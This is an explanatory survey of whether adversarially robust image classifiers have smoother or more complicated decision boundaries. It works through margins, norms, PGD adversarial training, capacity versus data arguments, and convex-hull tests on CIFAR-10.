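# Are the decision boundaries of adversarially robust image classifiers smoother or more complicated?

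## What is a decision boundary, and in what senses can it be complicated?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. In the early 2010s researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make such a network return a wrong label with high confidence. The main remedy since then has been to train networks on pictures altered in this way. A network divides the set of all possible images into regions, and this training reshapes them. Researchers disagree about whether the borders between the regions become simpler or more complicated, partly over the facts and partly because of the word "complicated".

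### Images as points, borders as surfaces

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each number at one of 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. If each number is a coordinate, the picture is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Almost every other point in that cube looks like television static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the average squared distance between two random points of the cube as 3,072/6 = 512, which puts them roughly 22.6 apart.

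For any point x the network computes one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the two scores are equal:

fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x)

The decision boundary is the part of this set where the tied scores of i and j are higher than all the others. Elsewhere in the set, some third class has a higher score than both, so crossing the set doesn't change the label. Just as one equation in two unknowns normally gives a curve, one equation in 3,072 unknowns normally gives a surface of 3,071 dimensions. An image's margin is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary.

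### The margin of a linear classifier

Margins are hard to compute for a neural network but easy for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. This difference is w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel value, w·x is the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and b is a constant. The boundary is the set of points x where the difference is zero, which is a flat sheet (a hyperplane) at right angles to w.

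Suppose a change r carries the image x exactly onto the boundary. Then w·(x + r) + b = 0, so w·r = −(w·x + b). The size of w·r can never exceed the length of w times the length of r, and it reaches that limit only when r points along w. The shortest r that does the job therefore has length

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

and this is the margin. With more than two classes several hyperplanes wall in the region around an image, and *DeepFool* (2015) takes the distance to the nearest of them. For a curved boundary the DeepFool method replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, steps to the approximate boundary and repeats, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains.

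*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows with a short calculation that the number of pixels has a large effect here. If every pixel value can move by at most ε, the most damaging change raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, so that every term moves the score difference in the same direction. With n values and weights of average size m, the score difference moves by εmn. For n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m, as much as moving 96 typical values across their entire range from 0 to 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are similar in size, random changes typically move the score difference by εm√n, which is about 1.7m, or 55 times less.

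Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% once they shifted every pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction for the classifier. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so this result shows that a flat boundary offers no protection if it is close to the images. We therefore need to measure a boundary's shape separately from its distance to the images.

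### Two ways to measure a small change

The margin formula measured the size of a change by its straight-line length, while the calculation with ε limited the change to any single value. These measures of size are called norms. The first is the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the second is the l-infinity norm, the largest entry ignoring sign. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed, so its meaning depends on the norm used.

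The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.0314, in the l-infinity norm, which means each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to that amount. The allowed changes form a box around the image. In l2 distance, the centres of the box's faces, where only one value changes, are 0.0314 from the image, and the corners, where every value changes by the full amount, are 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74, away.

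*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also covers the other common budget, an l2 length of 0.5. A perturbation of that length is well inside the box if it is spread evenly, which moves each value by about 2.3/255, but far outside it if it moves a single value across half its range. So neither budget contains the other, and a margin in one norm determines the margin in the other only to within a factor of 55.

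### Adversarial training, and how far it has got

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the network scores the true label y poorly on image x. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that this objective does not distinguish patterns that survive small pixel changes from patterns that do not. Any pattern that helps predict the label lowers the loss, including faint textures that an attacker can reverse.

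Adversarial training changes the objective. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the loss at each training image gives way to the worst loss anywhere within the budget:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An attack algorithm searches for the inner maximum. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within the budget, computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and shifts each value a small fixed step in that direction. It then moves any value outside the budget back to the limit, and repeats.

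Training alternates between attacking a batch of images and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Ten steps are now common, and each round of training then takes nine times as much compute as a standard one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

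No algorithm can search the whole box, so the maximum can only be approximated. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that one run comes close to the highest loss that gradient-based attacks can find, though there could still be a higher loss elsewhere in the box.

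The same gap affects testing. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. In practice, researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images still classified correctly, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues note. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, standardises the test with AutoAttack, a set of attacks, some of which use the network's internal workings and others only its outputs.

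In April 2026, the top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, by Bartoldson and colleagues, had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. A standard network in the same table had 94.78% and 0.0%, respectively. Mądry and colleagues' network, an important early robust network, had 44.04% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy measured with a set of attacks is an upper bound that further attacks can lower. The second-place network had 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel calls it the most robust network based on that figure, but further attacks lowered it to 73.10%.

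*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the Bartoldson network first. In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported 76.63% for a network with randomised internal states and no adversarial training, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They used a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks and warn that the leaderboard's figures are not directly comparable.

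The best network on the leaderboard classifies 93.68% of test images correctly, but only 73.71% under attack. For about one test image in five, then, it gives the right label but has a decision boundary inside the budget, so even a "robust network" is only partly robust. A robust accuracy of 100% is not a realistic ceiling either. Bartoldson and colleagues project that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with larger networks and more data. In a small study, they found that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some of those images no longer look like their original class.

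### What "complicated" can mean

At least five different properties go by this name in the dispute, and a boundary can have one without the others.

Curvature measures how sharply a curve or surface bends. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so smaller circles bend more sharply. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, and its principal curvatures measure the bending along each of a set of orthogonal directions. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at every smooth point. Paiton and colleagues use positive values where the boundary bows in towards the image, negative values where it bows away, and zero where it is flat in that direction.

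Curvature is an awkward measure for many common networks, however. Their units output the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, which makes the whole network exactly linear within each of a vast number of small regions. The boundary is then a patchwork of flat facets joined at creases, and its complexity can also be measured by the number of facets. Many facets need not mean sharp bending, since a mirror ball has hundreds and is still nearly round. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version tend to lie in different linear regions, and that a line in the attack direction crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. This counts against the assumption, in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that a network is close to linear over the distance of an attack.

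Some researchers care instead about the perimeter, the total size of the boundary surface. The useful version gives more weight to parts of the boundary with a lot of data nearby, since folds in a part of the cube with no photographs don't affect any photograph's label. Folds increase the perimeter, and so does having many scattered groups of images to separate, even when the boundary around each group is smooth.

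In a more abstract sense, a boundary is complicated if only a rich family of functions can express it. A circle, for example, requires a quadratic equation rather than a linear one. For neural networks, the practical measure is how large a network must be before some setting of its weights gives the required boundary. Mądry and colleagues use this sense when they link robustness to network capacity. This kind of complexity is a property of the whole boundary, so measurements near one image cannot determine it. A boundary could be almost flat near every image and still require a very large network to put all those flat stretches in the right places.

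Finally, a decision boundary can be complicated because many classes meet near an image. One photograph of a cat may be close only to the dog region, while another may be close to the regions of six other classes. Paiton and colleagues count the distinct wrong labels around each image and find that adversarial training usually increases the number.

The same change can make a boundary simpler in one of these senses but not in the others. For example, suppose the boundary between two classes in a plane is y = a sin(kx), which bends most at its crests, where the curvature is ak². Stretching the picture by a factor of two in both directions halves the curvature at the crests but doubles the length of the curve. The number of waves stays the same, and so does the kind of function needed to draw them.

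Adversarial training moves decision boundaries further from the images. If the boundary around an image only grew in scale, its curvature would fall even though its shape stayed the same. Curvature multiplied by the margin, the distance from the image to the boundary, would not change, so it is better than curvature alone for comparing shapes.

Mądry and colleagues argue that a boundary which keeps a whole box around every image on the correct side must be "significantly more complicated" than one that only separates the images, and the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* repeats the argument for a wider audience. Yet Paiton and colleagues measured the boundaries of trained networks and found that the robust networks had flatter ones. Both groups can be right if they mean different things by "complicated". They can also both be right if today's networks, which still leave one test image in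 five too close to a boundary, do not yet have the kind of boundary that Mądry and colleagues describe.

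## Why might a robust classifier need a more complicated boundary?

The case for a more complicated boundary starts from a drawing by Mądry and colleagues. The first panel shows two classes of points in a plane, separated by a straight line. The second adds a square around each point, which is the shape of an l-infinity budget in two dimensions, and the line cuts through several of the squares. Stars mark adversarial examples in the corners that fall on the wrong side of the line. In the last panel, a winding curve separates the squares of one class from those of the other.

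### A worked example with three points

Suppose class A contains the points (−1, 0.2) and (1, 0.2), and class B contains the point (0, −0.2). The line y = 0 separates the classes and passes 0.2 from each point. No straight line has a larger margin. If a line separates the classes with margin m, both A points lie at least m from it on the same side, so their midpoint, (0, 0.2), does too. The B point lies at least m away on the other side. The midpoint and the B point are 0.4 apart, so m is at most 0.2.

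Now draw a ball of radius 0.5 (in the plane, a disc) around each point. The nearest A and B points are √(1² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.08 apart, so the A balls do not overlap the B ball, and a classifier that is robust to perturbations of length 0.5 exists. Its boundary cannot be straight, because a straight one has a margin of 0.2 at most. One boundary that works comes from the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest known example. It has the shape of a tent,

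y = 1.25 − 2.5|x|

with class B inside and class A outside, and its distance from each of the three points is 0.54.

The boundary must bend more as the perturbation budget grows. Suppose the boundary is a symmetrical tent with straight sides. With balls of radius 0.2, the sides can lie flat. They must slope by at least 12 degrees for radius 0.3, 26 degrees for 0.4 and 46 degrees for 0.5. At radius 0.54, the balls touch and the slope is 68 degrees.

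The nearest-neighbour boundary bends only at (0, 1.25), which is 1.45 from all three points, nearly three times as far as the closest parts of the boundary. Curvature measured at the boundary points closest to the data would therefore be zero, just as it is for the straight line. But the nearest-neighbour boundary has two facets instead of one, and no linear function can produce it.

Zack Davis, in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, applies the argument to images and calls high-dimensional balls "spiky". In the usual CIFAR-10 box, the corners are 55 times as far from the image as the centres of the faces, so a boundary can cut off corners while staying well clear of the face centres. Davis infers that the boundary is complicated from Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks need to be larger, and offers no separate evidence. Davis also quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano,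 who guessed in 2018 that the smallest network that classifies all perturbed images correctly would be larger than the smallest one that gets most of them right. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

### Mądry's experiment on network size

Mądry and colleagues tested the argument by varying the size of the network. They began with MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their smallest network had two filters (pattern detectors that slide across the image) in its first layer, four in its second, and then 64 ordinary units. They doubled its size repeatedly and trained each version on plain images and on attacked ones, in which each pixel value could change by up to 0.3.

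Small networks that could learn to read the digits under standard training failed to do so when trained against PGD, and gave every image the same label. Such a classifier is perfectly robust because it has no decision boundary for an attack to cross, but it is useless for reading digits.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide, giving it roughly a hundred times as many weights.

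| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training: loss on plain training images | 0.00357 | 0.00371 |
| PGD training: loss on attacked training images | 1.11 | 0.0218 |
| PGD training: accuracy on plain test images | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| PGD training: accuracy on attacked test images | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The narrow network fitted the plain training images as well as the wide one, but its loss on attacked training images was 51 times higher. This is good evidence that fitting the boxes takes a larger network than fitting the images, at least with this design and training method. It is weaker evidence about the boundary's shape, because larger networks are often easier to train as well as more expressive.

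The last row of the table gives the capacity argument much less support. The wide network almost eliminated the loss on attacked training images, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 2.1 percentage points higher. The boundary it found around the training boxes mostly failed to protect new images.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, make the comparison between balls and points exact for common piecewise linear networks. They measure the size of the balls by ρ, the radius divided by half the smallest distance between examples of different classes, so the closest balls of different classes touch at ρ = 1. In the three-point example, a straight line can separate the balls by class up to ρ = 0.37.

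Fitting N points without balls takes about √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues prove that adding balls doesn't increase this number if ρ is below 1/(5N√d), where d is the number of dimensions. Larger balls require more weights, and some sets of points need at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units in the network's first layer. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions, the guarantee that robustness requires no extra weights holds only up to a ρ of about 0.00000007, far below any value used in practice. However, these results concern the worst possible arrangement of points, and photographs may be easier to fit.

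### Nakkiran's constructions

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, distinguishes three reasons why robust classifiers might be hard to obtain. Learning one could take more data or more computation, or the classifier could have to be more complex. To show that complexity alone can be the obstacle, Nakkiran constructs classification tasks where a simple classifier is accurate even under random noise, but only a more complex one is robust to adversarial perturbations.

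In one construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the input's n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. "Simple" here means linear.

Suppose n = 100,000 and the classifier returns the sign of the sum of the coordinates. Each coordinate is shifted towards the correct label by 0.02 on average, so the sum averages about 2,000 in the correct direction. Its standard deviation is about √100,000 ≈ 316, so a wrong sign requires a deviation more than six times that size, which happens on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Random noise of up to 0.5 in every coordinate typically moves the sum by only about 91.

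An attacker with the same budget moves every coordinate by 0.5 in the harmful direction, which shifts the sum by 50,000 and erases the lead of 2,000. Changing the weights does not help, because for any linear classifier the average lead is at most 0.02 times the total size of the weights, while the attacker can remove 0.5 times that total. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier's error rate under attack stays above a fixed constant, however large n is.

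A linear classifier can gain some robustness by ignoring most of the input. If it uses a single coordinate, a change of 0.5 cannot turn +1 into a negative number, so attacks have no effect, but the classifier is wrong 49% of the time. If it adds up three coordinates, it withstands the attack only when all three agree with the label, which happens for 13% of inputs. Using more coordinates makes the classifier more accurate on clean inputs but more fragile under attack. This trade-off comes from the restriction to linear classifiers. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that when the classifier can be arbitrarily complex, the accuracy lost to robustness shrinks to zero as the attack budget does.

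The robust classifier rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 and then adds them up. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so the error rate is the same under attack as on clean inputs, at less than one in a billion.

Rounding turns the plain sum's boundary, a single flat sheet, into a very jagged one. The new boundary lies where one coordinate crosses zero while the others are evenly split between positive and negative. With three coordinates, it has 6 flat pieces that meet at right angles. With eleven, it has 2,772, and every two further coordinates multiply the number by more than four. This boundary is very complicated if measured by its number of flat pieces, but the rule that generates it is still "round, then add". Trained networks can learn this kind of rule. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network had learned to threshold the pixels, which is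 a form of rounding.

Rounding adds little to a simple classifier, so Nakkiran gives another construction in which the gap is exponential. The input is a string z of n random bits plus one more coordinate, equal to ε·g(z). The label is g(z), where g is a function that no algorithm can compute much better than by guessing unless it runs for time exponential in n. A standard classifier can read the label from the extra coordinate without error. An attacker with budget ε can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute g from z.

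Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that g could instead be too hard only for networks of a certain size. Both constructions prove that robustness can require a more complex classifier, but whether photographs resemble either construction is an empirical question.

### Intricate boundaries from small families

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) agree in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that robust boundaries may have to look more intricate, but argue that the classifier need not be more complex in the statistical sense. Statisticians often measure the complexity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, since they can split three points in a triangle in all eight ways but cannot do the same for any four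 points.

Sanyal and colleagues' example is a grid of whole-number points (a, b) in the plane, coloured by whether a + b is even or odd, as on a chessboard. The data occupy small discs around the points (a, a) and (a, a + 1), which run diagonally across the grid. The line y = x + ½ separates the two colours but passes only 0.35 from the centres of the discs, whereas the edges of the chessboard squares are 0.5 away. The chessboard boundary is therefore more robust. It also looks far more complicated, but the family of chessboard classifiers in the proof has a VC dimension one lower than that of straight lines.

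This works because the family contains very few classifiers, and whoever chose it already knew that the answer was a chessboard. A network that starts from pixel values doesn't have that knowledge built in. Still, the example shows that the wiggliness of a boundary is, by itself, a poor guide to how much data is needed to learn it. A suitable representation of the input, such as "even or odd" in place of position, can make a wiggly boundary easy to learn.

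Sanyal and colleagues also trained three small networks on blobs of points in a plane and compared their boundaries with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The networks' boundaries were all much simpler and ran close to many of the blobs. Even the network with two layers of 1,000 units each had a simple boundary, so the researchers attribute the result to standard training's tendency to settle on simple boundaries. On the chessboard problem, adversarial training produced a more intricate boundary and a wider margin than standard training. These comparisons were made by eye on two-dimensional plots, and networks trained on photographs may behave differently.

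Another of their experiments suggests that adversarial training can also simplify a boundary, because a network that misclassifies isolated examples doesn't have to bend its boundary around them. On data made of circles of different sizes, standard training classified every circle correctly, but with tiny margins around many of them. Adversarial training misclassified the smallest circles and left more room around the rest. The researchers saw a similar effect when they assigned random labels to 15% of the MNIST images. A standard network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels.

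### Room between the classes

A classifier can separate the balls around images of different classes only if those balls do not overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this for four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the smallest l-infinity distance between two training images of different classes is 0.212, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. The balls would overlap only at a perturbation budget above 0.106, more than three times the usual 0.031. Classes in the other datasets are also far enough apart, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images.

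Yang and colleagues then prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are this well separated. Let 2r be the smallest distance between the classes. For each class i, define a score

sᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and choose the class with the lowest score. An image in class y is at distance zero from its own class, so its score for y is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is at least 2. If an attacker moves the image by less than r, its distance to any class changes by less than r, and every score changes by less than 1. The score for y remains below 1, the others remain above 1, and the label does not change.

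These scores vary slowly, by at most 1/r per unit of distance, but the boundary can still be complicated. If the classes contained only the three points in the worked example, this classifier's boundary would be the tent, with its crease. With thousands of images per class, the boundary would have a crease wherever a different image became the nearest. Yang and colleagues' result shows that robustness and accuracy are compatible on such data, but it is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' claim about the boundary.

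It also doesn't follow that anyone can learn this classifier. The formula uses the distance to the nearest member of each class, including images that nobody has collected. With only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and its guarantee for a new image depends on a training image of the same class being close by. For a CIFAR-10 test image at least 0.220 from every training image of another class, the classifier guarantees the right label under perturbations of up to 0.031 only if some training image of the same class is within 0.158. In the l-infinity norm, this means that none of the 3,072 values may differ by more than 0.158 between the two photographs, which is a very demanding condition.

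Yang and colleagues' networks had this difficulty with new images. Under attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of the training images correctly but only 43.5% of the test images. Its scores also varied about one-sixteenth as much within the budget as a standard network's, so it had much of the slow variation that the proof requires without the robustness on new images.

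Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, reply that the slowly varying classifier may still be too complicated for a network of realistic size. They prove that about N × d weights are enough to classify N well-separated training images robustly, but that the number needed to be robust on new images as well can grow exponentially with d. This holds even for some classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly, and for arbitrarily small budgets. A flat boundary can be accurate while a robust one has to bend, as in the three-point example, and a boundary in many dimensions can have a vast number of such bends. If the images lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with k instead, which is far smaller but still very large unless k is small. Like Kim and colleagues' bounds, these results concern the worst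 case.

### Is the real problem a lack of data?

Prach and Lampert (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They argue that today's networks are large enough but are trained on too few images.

Their theorem uses a construction very similar to Nakkiran's exponential one. Each input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and an unknown function φ of those coordinates determines the label. The last coordinate also encodes the label, but with a small magnitude. A standard classifier uses this coordinate and is always right. An attacker can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute φ, which could be any function.

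For 50,000 training examples, the theorem uses 23 dimensions. The first 22 coordinates have 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible combinations, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data always solves the problem when a robust classifier exists. With a margin of 0.106, half the measured gap between CIFAR-10 classes, their formula gives 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and real photographs have far more structure than the proof assumes.

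Prach and Lampert used networks whose scores can never change by more than the distance the input moves. This makes it possible to guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size, here an l2 length of 36/255 (about 0.14), changes an image's label. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly with such a guarantee. Prach and Lampert trained the networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, making more passes through the smaller ones to keep the total computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Additional computation on the same data helped much less.

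Prach and Lampert also tested capacity directly by training for 3,000 passes without the usual random alterations of the images. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even for perturbations of length 1, seven times the usual budget, but did much worse on test images. They conclude that capacity "is not the current bottleneck". They add that much larger datasets would require larger networks, since a network that can fit 50,000 balls may not be able to fit the balls around every possible photograph.

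CIFAR-10 also has directions that resemble the faint coordinate in the theorem. Prach and Lampert ranked 3,072 orthogonal directions in image space by how much the images vary along them, and removed the top 512. The remaining directions contain only about 2% of the variation, but a standard network trained on them alone reached about 85% test accuracy. A standard network that used only the top 16 directions, which contain 72% of the variation, reached about 43%. When they kept the top 16 and everything below the top 512, standard accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%. Small perturbations can erase the information in the faint directions, so a robust network has to rely on the strong ones, from which it is harder to generalise.

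This evidence fits the last row of Mądry and colleagues' table, where using a hundred times as many weights hardly improved accuracy on attacked test images. A shortage of data explains recent networks' poor results on new images better than a shortage of capacity does.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that when the family of classifiers is fixed in advance and success is measured against the best of them, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This does not imply that robust boundaries are simple. It is also consistent with Prach and Lampert's theorem, because in their construction the two kinds of learner need different families. The standard learner needs only the rule "read the last coordinate", while the robust learner has to search among all possible functions of the other coordinates. That family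 is so rich that ordinary learning within it would take just as much data. In this construction, the robust learner needs more data because it needs a more complex family.

This choice may not be necessary for real images. Earlier work that *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) builds on implies that when the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, an efficient algorithm can match the accuracy of the best classifier in a family of robust ones. This is possible because robust classifiers have little data near their boundaries. But the classifier that the algorithm returns may not be robust. One question motivating the 2026 paper is whether every robust classifier has a robust approximation that is easy to compute.

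## Do trained robust networks bend their boundaries around more points?

We can't infer what trained networks do from theorems about worst-case data. In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) looked for places in CIFAR-10 where robustness would force a boundary to bend, then compared how robust and standard networks label a point at each one.

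### The convex hull test

The convex hull of a set of points consists of the points and all their weighted averages. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a filled triangle. If all the points lie on one side of a flat boundary, so does their hull.

Kienitz and colleagues' test starts with a training image and its d nearest neighbours in one other class, where d is the number of dimensions (3,072 for CIFAR-10). A flat boundary can split d + 1 points in any way unless they are specially aligned, so it can separate the image from these neighbours. The researchers then project the image onto the neighbours' convex hull, by finding the point of the hull closest to the image. If this projected point should have the image's label, no flat boundary can classify all the points correctly, because any flat boundary that keeps the neighbours on one side also keeps the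 projected point on that side.

In the three-point example from the previous section, the B point is (0, −0.2) and its two neighbours are (−1, 0.2) and (1, 0.2). The neighbours' hull is the segment between them, and its closest point to the B point is (0, 0.2), at a distance of 0.4. Each neighbour is 1.08 from the B point, so balls around the three points can have a radius of up to 0.54 without overlapping. The ball around the B point can therefore reach the hull before it touches another ball. A classifier that is robust at a radius of 0.5 must label (0, 0.2) as B, so its boundary has to bend.

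Kienitz and colleagues ran the test on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images against each of the nine other classes, for a total of 450,000 image-class pairs. The closest two images of different classes are 2.751 apart in the l2 norm, so balls of radius 1.375 around images of different classes do not overlap. The smallest distance from an image to another class's hull is 0.578. The distance is below 1.375 in 132 pairs, and the researchers call the projected points in these pairs critical.

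Each critical point is an average of other photographs, so most look like heavily blurred copies of the original image, with no recognisable object. When Kienitz and colleagues used only the two nearest neighbours, the smallest distance rose to 2.313 and no critical points remained. The 132 points come from images in just five classes: airplane, bird, deer, frog and ship. For birds and ships, the neighbours are often airplanes, perhaps because all three tend to have plain blue or grey backgrounds.

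### How robust and standard networks label the points

The researchers took thirteen published robust networks and retrained each design from scratch with ordinary training. They checked how often each network gave a critical point the same label as the original image. They repeated this on a larger set of 26,608 points, for which the hull only has to be closer to the image than half the distance from the image to its nearest neighbour. The table gives the share of points that kept the label for four of the networks, from groups led by Andriushchenko, Ding, Rebuffi and Rice.

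| Network | 132 points: standard copy | 132 points: robust | 26,608 points: standard copy | 26,608 points: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko | 62% | 79% | 32% | 62% |
| Ding | 52% | 93% | 34% | 57% |
| Rebuffi | 50% | 94% | 30% | 65% |
| Rice | 54% | 92% | 35% | 57% |

The robust network kept the label more often than its standard copy in all thirteen comparisons, on both sets of points. On the 132 points, the standard copies kept the label 43% to 64% of the time, and the robust networks kept it 61% to 95% of the time. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that robust networks learn more complex decision boundaries.

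The result is consistent, but the conclusion needs several further assumptions. Keeping the label implies a bend only if the network classifies the neighbours correctly. If it mislabels some of the neighbours that make up the average, a flat boundary may be enough to keep the label. Kienitz and colleagues assume a boundary that classifies every training image correctly. This assumption is riskier for robust networks, since Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training tends to leave unusual images misclassified.

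The two networks in each pair may also differ in ways other than adversarial training, because the researchers retrained the copies on the original training images alone. One of the thirteen "robust" networks, by Hendrycks and colleagues, was trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each image and involves no adversarial attacks. It still kept the label on 76% of the critical points, compared with 50% for its copy, so adversarial training isn't necessary for this effect.

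A larger problem is generalizing from 132 critical points to the whole boundary. A standard network that doesn't bend around one of these points could still bend elsewhere. Kienitz and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a locally more complex boundary is also more complex globally. To support this, they cite evidence that deep networks form one connected region per class, but a connected region can have a simple or a complicated border. The number of critical points also depends on image size. Shrinking the photographs from 32 to 30 pixels across raised it from 132 to 236, and enlarging them to 34 pixels raised it to 283.

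### What budget forces a bend?

Kienitz and colleagues treat 0.578 as the perturbation size at which robustness starts to require a more complex boundary on CIFAR-10. This threshold applies when only one image moves and its neighbours stay fixed. Adversarial training is meant to protect a ball around every training image, including the neighbours, so the boundary has to bend at a smaller perturbation size.

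The flat boundary with the widest margin runs halfway between the image and the hull. Its margin is half the hull distance, or 0.289 for the closest CIFAR-10 pair, and any larger perturbation budget requires a bend. In the three-point example, the hull distance is 0.4, so no straight line can have a margin above 0.2. This is consistent with the researchers' method, which finds the projected point by computing the widest-margin flat boundary and reflecting the image across it. They also note that the set remains separable for perturbations below half the hull distance.

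The correction matters for MNIST, where the smallest hull distance is 1.654 and half the distance between the closest images of different classes is 1.199. Because the hull distance is larger, Kienitz and colleagues draw no conclusion about the boundary. But half the hull distance is 0.827, so robustness to budgets between 0.827 and 1.199 would require some bending on MNIST too.

At the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in the l2 norm, a pair requires a bend if its hull distance is below 1.0. At least one and at most 132 of the 450,000 pairs meet this condition, because the closest pair does and only 132 pairs have a hull distance below 1.375. This is a minimum, because the test compares one image with one class at a time, and groups with several images on each side could force further bends.

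The necessary bends can also be gentle. If the boundary near the closest pair has the tent shape of the three-point example, sides that slope by about 9 degrees are steep enough for a budget of 0.5, because the neighbours are at least 2.751 from the image. A boundary could bend this much in a few places and still be flatter on average than a standard network's.

The l-infinity budget of 8/255 is harder to compare. Kienitz and colleagues calculate that changing about 340 values by 8/255 moves an image further than 0.578. The budget therefore allows some points at that distance, but it may not allow the projected point, which lies in one particular direction. If the difference between the image and the projected point were spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each would change by 2.7/255, which is within the budget. If the difference were concentrated in a few values, the projected point could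 fall outside the budget.

### Are the extra bends a mistake?

Most critical points show no recognisable object, so Kienitz and colleagues argue that training a network to give them the original image's label amounts to adding label noise. On this view, 0.578 is also an upper limit on sensible l2 perturbations for CIFAR-10, and a network gains little by bending its boundary to include blurred, ambiguous pictures. Most of the robust networks labelled these pictures with less confidence than the standard copies did. For Rebuffi's design, average confidence where the label stayed the same was 64% for the robust network and 84% for the copy.

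To test the argument, the researchers added critical points to the training data of a small network. Adding 132 points made no measurable difference. Adding 26,608 points lowered test accuracy when they had the original images' labels, but raised it when they had the neighbours' labels. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, test accuracy fell with either set of labels.

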